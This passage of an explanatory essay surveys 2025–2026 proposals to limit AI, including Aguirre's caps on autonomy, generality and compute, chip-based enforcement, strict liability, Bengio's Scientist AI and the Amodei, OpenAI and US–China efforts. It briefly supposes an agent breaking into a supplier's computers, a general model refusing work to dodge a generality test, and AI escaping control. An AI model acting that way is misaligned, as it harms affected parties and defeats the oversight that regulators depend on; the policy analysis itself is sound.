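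The two findings are compatible, because the work AI doesn't do limits the overall speedup. Under the earlier formula with an elasticity of 0.5, AI doing 26% of the research for free would make research about 35% faster if the people it replaced did nothing else, and about 83% faster if they all moved to the remaining work. The pace may have picked up since. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

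### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He would allow powerful AI but keep developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long or complex tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it does a wide range of tasks, including some that its developers didn't train it for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

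The first three rows below follow Aguirre's own examples, and the last applies his definitions to newer systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how well it drives |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| GPT-4, used as a chatbot | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Office agent built on a leading 2026 model | Strong | Strong | Strong, or close to it |

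A developer could freely train a system with one strong property, though some uses might need approval. For a system with two, the developer would have to register before training, then show before release that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level. For a system with all three, the government would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and the developer would have to guarantee before release that the system is controllable and has an off switch that nobody can remove. Developers can't yet guarantee this for a general agent, so the rule would effectively ban general agents for now.

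The last row is a problem for rlsj's clerk. An agent that only processes invoices doesn't qualify as narrow if it runs on a general model, because Aguirre reserves that category for systems designed and trained for a fixed, limited set of tasks. The employer would have to pay for a specialized system or have a person control the important steps, and either would reduce the savings.

Aguirre adds limits on computing power, because it is easier to measure than capability. No developer could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a system, or more than 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. The training limit is about 50 times what GPT-4 used, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The limit on running a system is roughly the speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, those chips would reach the training limit in about four months.

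Governments could enforce these limits through advanced AI chips. One company makes the machines needed to manufacture them, and one manufacturer produces the vast majority of the chips. The manufacturer could design them to stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. The authority could also check a chip's location by timing its response to a message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away.

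The limits would weaken as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable systems, after three years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what took about 16 times as many at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered computers that many ordinary businesses own.

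Finally, Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm. If such an agent broke into a supplier's computers today, the supplier would normally have to prove that somebody was careless, which is difficult when nobody fully understands the agent. Under strict liability, the supplier would only have to prove that the agent did the damage, and it could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, which would give them a reason to prefer such systems. A legislature could pass the liability rules sooner than the rest of the plan.

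### Other places to draw the line

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, would build AI that is general but not autonomous. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and wouldn't act. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

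An employer could ask a Scientist AI how likely an AI clerk's next step is to cause serious harm, and block the step if the probability is too high. That could make oversight much cheaper. But the clerk would still be an agent, and a Scientist AI, like other oracles, might be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio hopes to keep it from manipulating its readers by training it only to estimate what is true, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers.

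In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning extremely capable AI that serves people, usually works in a particular field and has limited autonomy. Medicine is his main example. Earlier that year, Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while physicians working without books or colleagues averaged 20%. But the system did this by coordinating copies of a general language model. Suleyman's proposal would therefore limit the products Microsoft sells more than the general models needed to build them, and it doesn't bind other companies.

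The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Bengio signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The statement is only one sentence long and doesn't specify how to enforce the ban. It would also allow AI far more capable than rlsj's workers, since a developer could build AI that does every job as well as a skilled human without violating the ban.

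### Whether a regulator could find the boundary

A regulator can test whether a single system is general by giving it work outside its job, such as asking an invoice-processing system to plan a menu or write a program. But a general model might fail this test only because its developer told it to refuse such work, so the regulator would also have to test the system after a little retraining, which sometimes restores removed skills.

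Groups of narrow workers are harder to judge. The five agents that answered the widow's letter for the electricity company were each narrow, but together they did something broader. Aguirre would allow such a combination to be both general and highly capable as long as people can understand and control it, so even his plan doesn't stop at narrow workers in the strict sense.

His method of counting would at least prevent the most obvious evasion, because it adds up all the computing power behind an answer, including that of every contributing model and of any larger model used to train a smaller one. If ten specialists that each took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train produce an answer together, the total is 2 × 10²⁷, which is over the limit. But ten specialists that took 10²⁵ operations each would use only a tenth of the limit, and they might still be able to do most office work between them. The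 regulator would have to test the whole group on unfamiliar tasks, which is feasible if one company sells the group as a product.

The term "tool AI" has more than one meaning, so it doesn't settle whether a society could stop at narrow workers. Karnofsky used it for AI that proposes actions and leaves the decision to a person. Aguirre uses it more broadly, for AI under guaranteed human control, and includes some agents. A critic can object that under Aguirre's definition, "build only tool AI" means little more than "build AI safely", which nobody opposes.

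The objection is a fair criticism of the plan's name, but not of the whole plan. Aguirre wants developers to state how likely a failure is and give evidence for the figure, as aircraft makers do, and they could not sell a system without that evidence. People would also have to make the key decisions. But engineers can currently prove that a program meets such requirements only if it is short. Until better guarantees exist, the plan depends mainly on its limits on computing power and on combining the three properties.

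### The case against stopping

The most direct objection is that people will die of diseases that AGI could have cured. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without AGI and considers this a real drawback. But he argues in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, that a society can still build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, but may be unable to undo a disaster.

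How long to wait for AGI depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. Suppose AGI would save 30 million lives a year, roughly half of all deaths. In a population of about 8 billion, a 0.4% chance of killing everyone carries about the same expected loss. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. Safety research during that year might do that, but merely waiting would not.

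The writer Karl von Wendt replies that specialized AI could deliver most of the benefits. Cars, planes and washing machines have transformed life, though none of them can do everything, and he thinks a system like AlphaFold may be worth more to humanity than a chatbot. If specialized tools could save 10 million of those 30 million lives, deaths from waiting would fall by a third. Von Wendt concedes that many separate systems may cost more to develop than one general system, and could never match a superintelligence that shared human goals. He also acknowledges that narrow systems could help people do great harm, or combine into something like AGI.

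His argument is strong for problems that specialists can define and check, such as predicting the shape of a protein. It is weaker when the hard part is deciding what to study or combining knowledge from distant fields, although human scientists with good tools could still do that part more slowly. Yudkowsky raises a different problem. He thinks people need a powerful AI to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Specialized tools for monitoring chips might do this instead, but only if governments agreed to use them early enough.

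The hardest objection is that rivals would continue. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, another chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes four ways a race for AGI could end. Agreement or outside force could stop it, one side could win and stop the others, the rivals could destroy one another's ability to continue, or they could all reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects that a country about to lose would consider an attack, and that a country that won would lose control of what it had built. He concludes that the race ends well only if it is stopped, but that nobody can safely stop alone.

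The race may be less even than that. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead. But that lead wouldn't allow it to stop permanently, and China would have little reason to accept limits that kept it behind.

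### The calls and agreements of 2026

Amodei's September essay called for slower AI development, with outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and an effort to reach agreement with China. Employees of leading AI companies addressed the same subject in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei did not propose stopping, and wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

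On November 30 Amodei went further and proposed principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under his proposal, regulators could block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set those levels. There would also be a 60- to 90-day wait before anyone could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, except for safety work. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model.

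The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers per hour to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was improving itself, so waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks. Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

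OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded the same day with a proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI may become. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), they warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." Companies would have to prove their safeguards before raising the limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by how accurately a model predicts text, though its chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories calculate this differently. UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't explain what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

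None of this was law at the beginning of December. The White House accord that the companies signed in September was voluntary and covered their internal controls and outside audits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would impose costs that large companies can afford and startups can't.

The United States and China agreed on somewhat more than in September. Their new dialogue is meant to cover methods of testing models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to establish "minimum guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that neither country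 should launch a major military operation without a human involved. But at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The military agreement would restrict autonomy in one field, if both sides keep to it. Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals would restrict how fast AI improves or how capable it becomes. None of the three would limit generality, so a company that complied with all of them could still sell a general agent to do a clerk's work. Amodei's law would give specialized systems a small advantage, because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A small firm with a narrow invoice program would avoid audits and waiting periods, but its customers could still choose the general agent.
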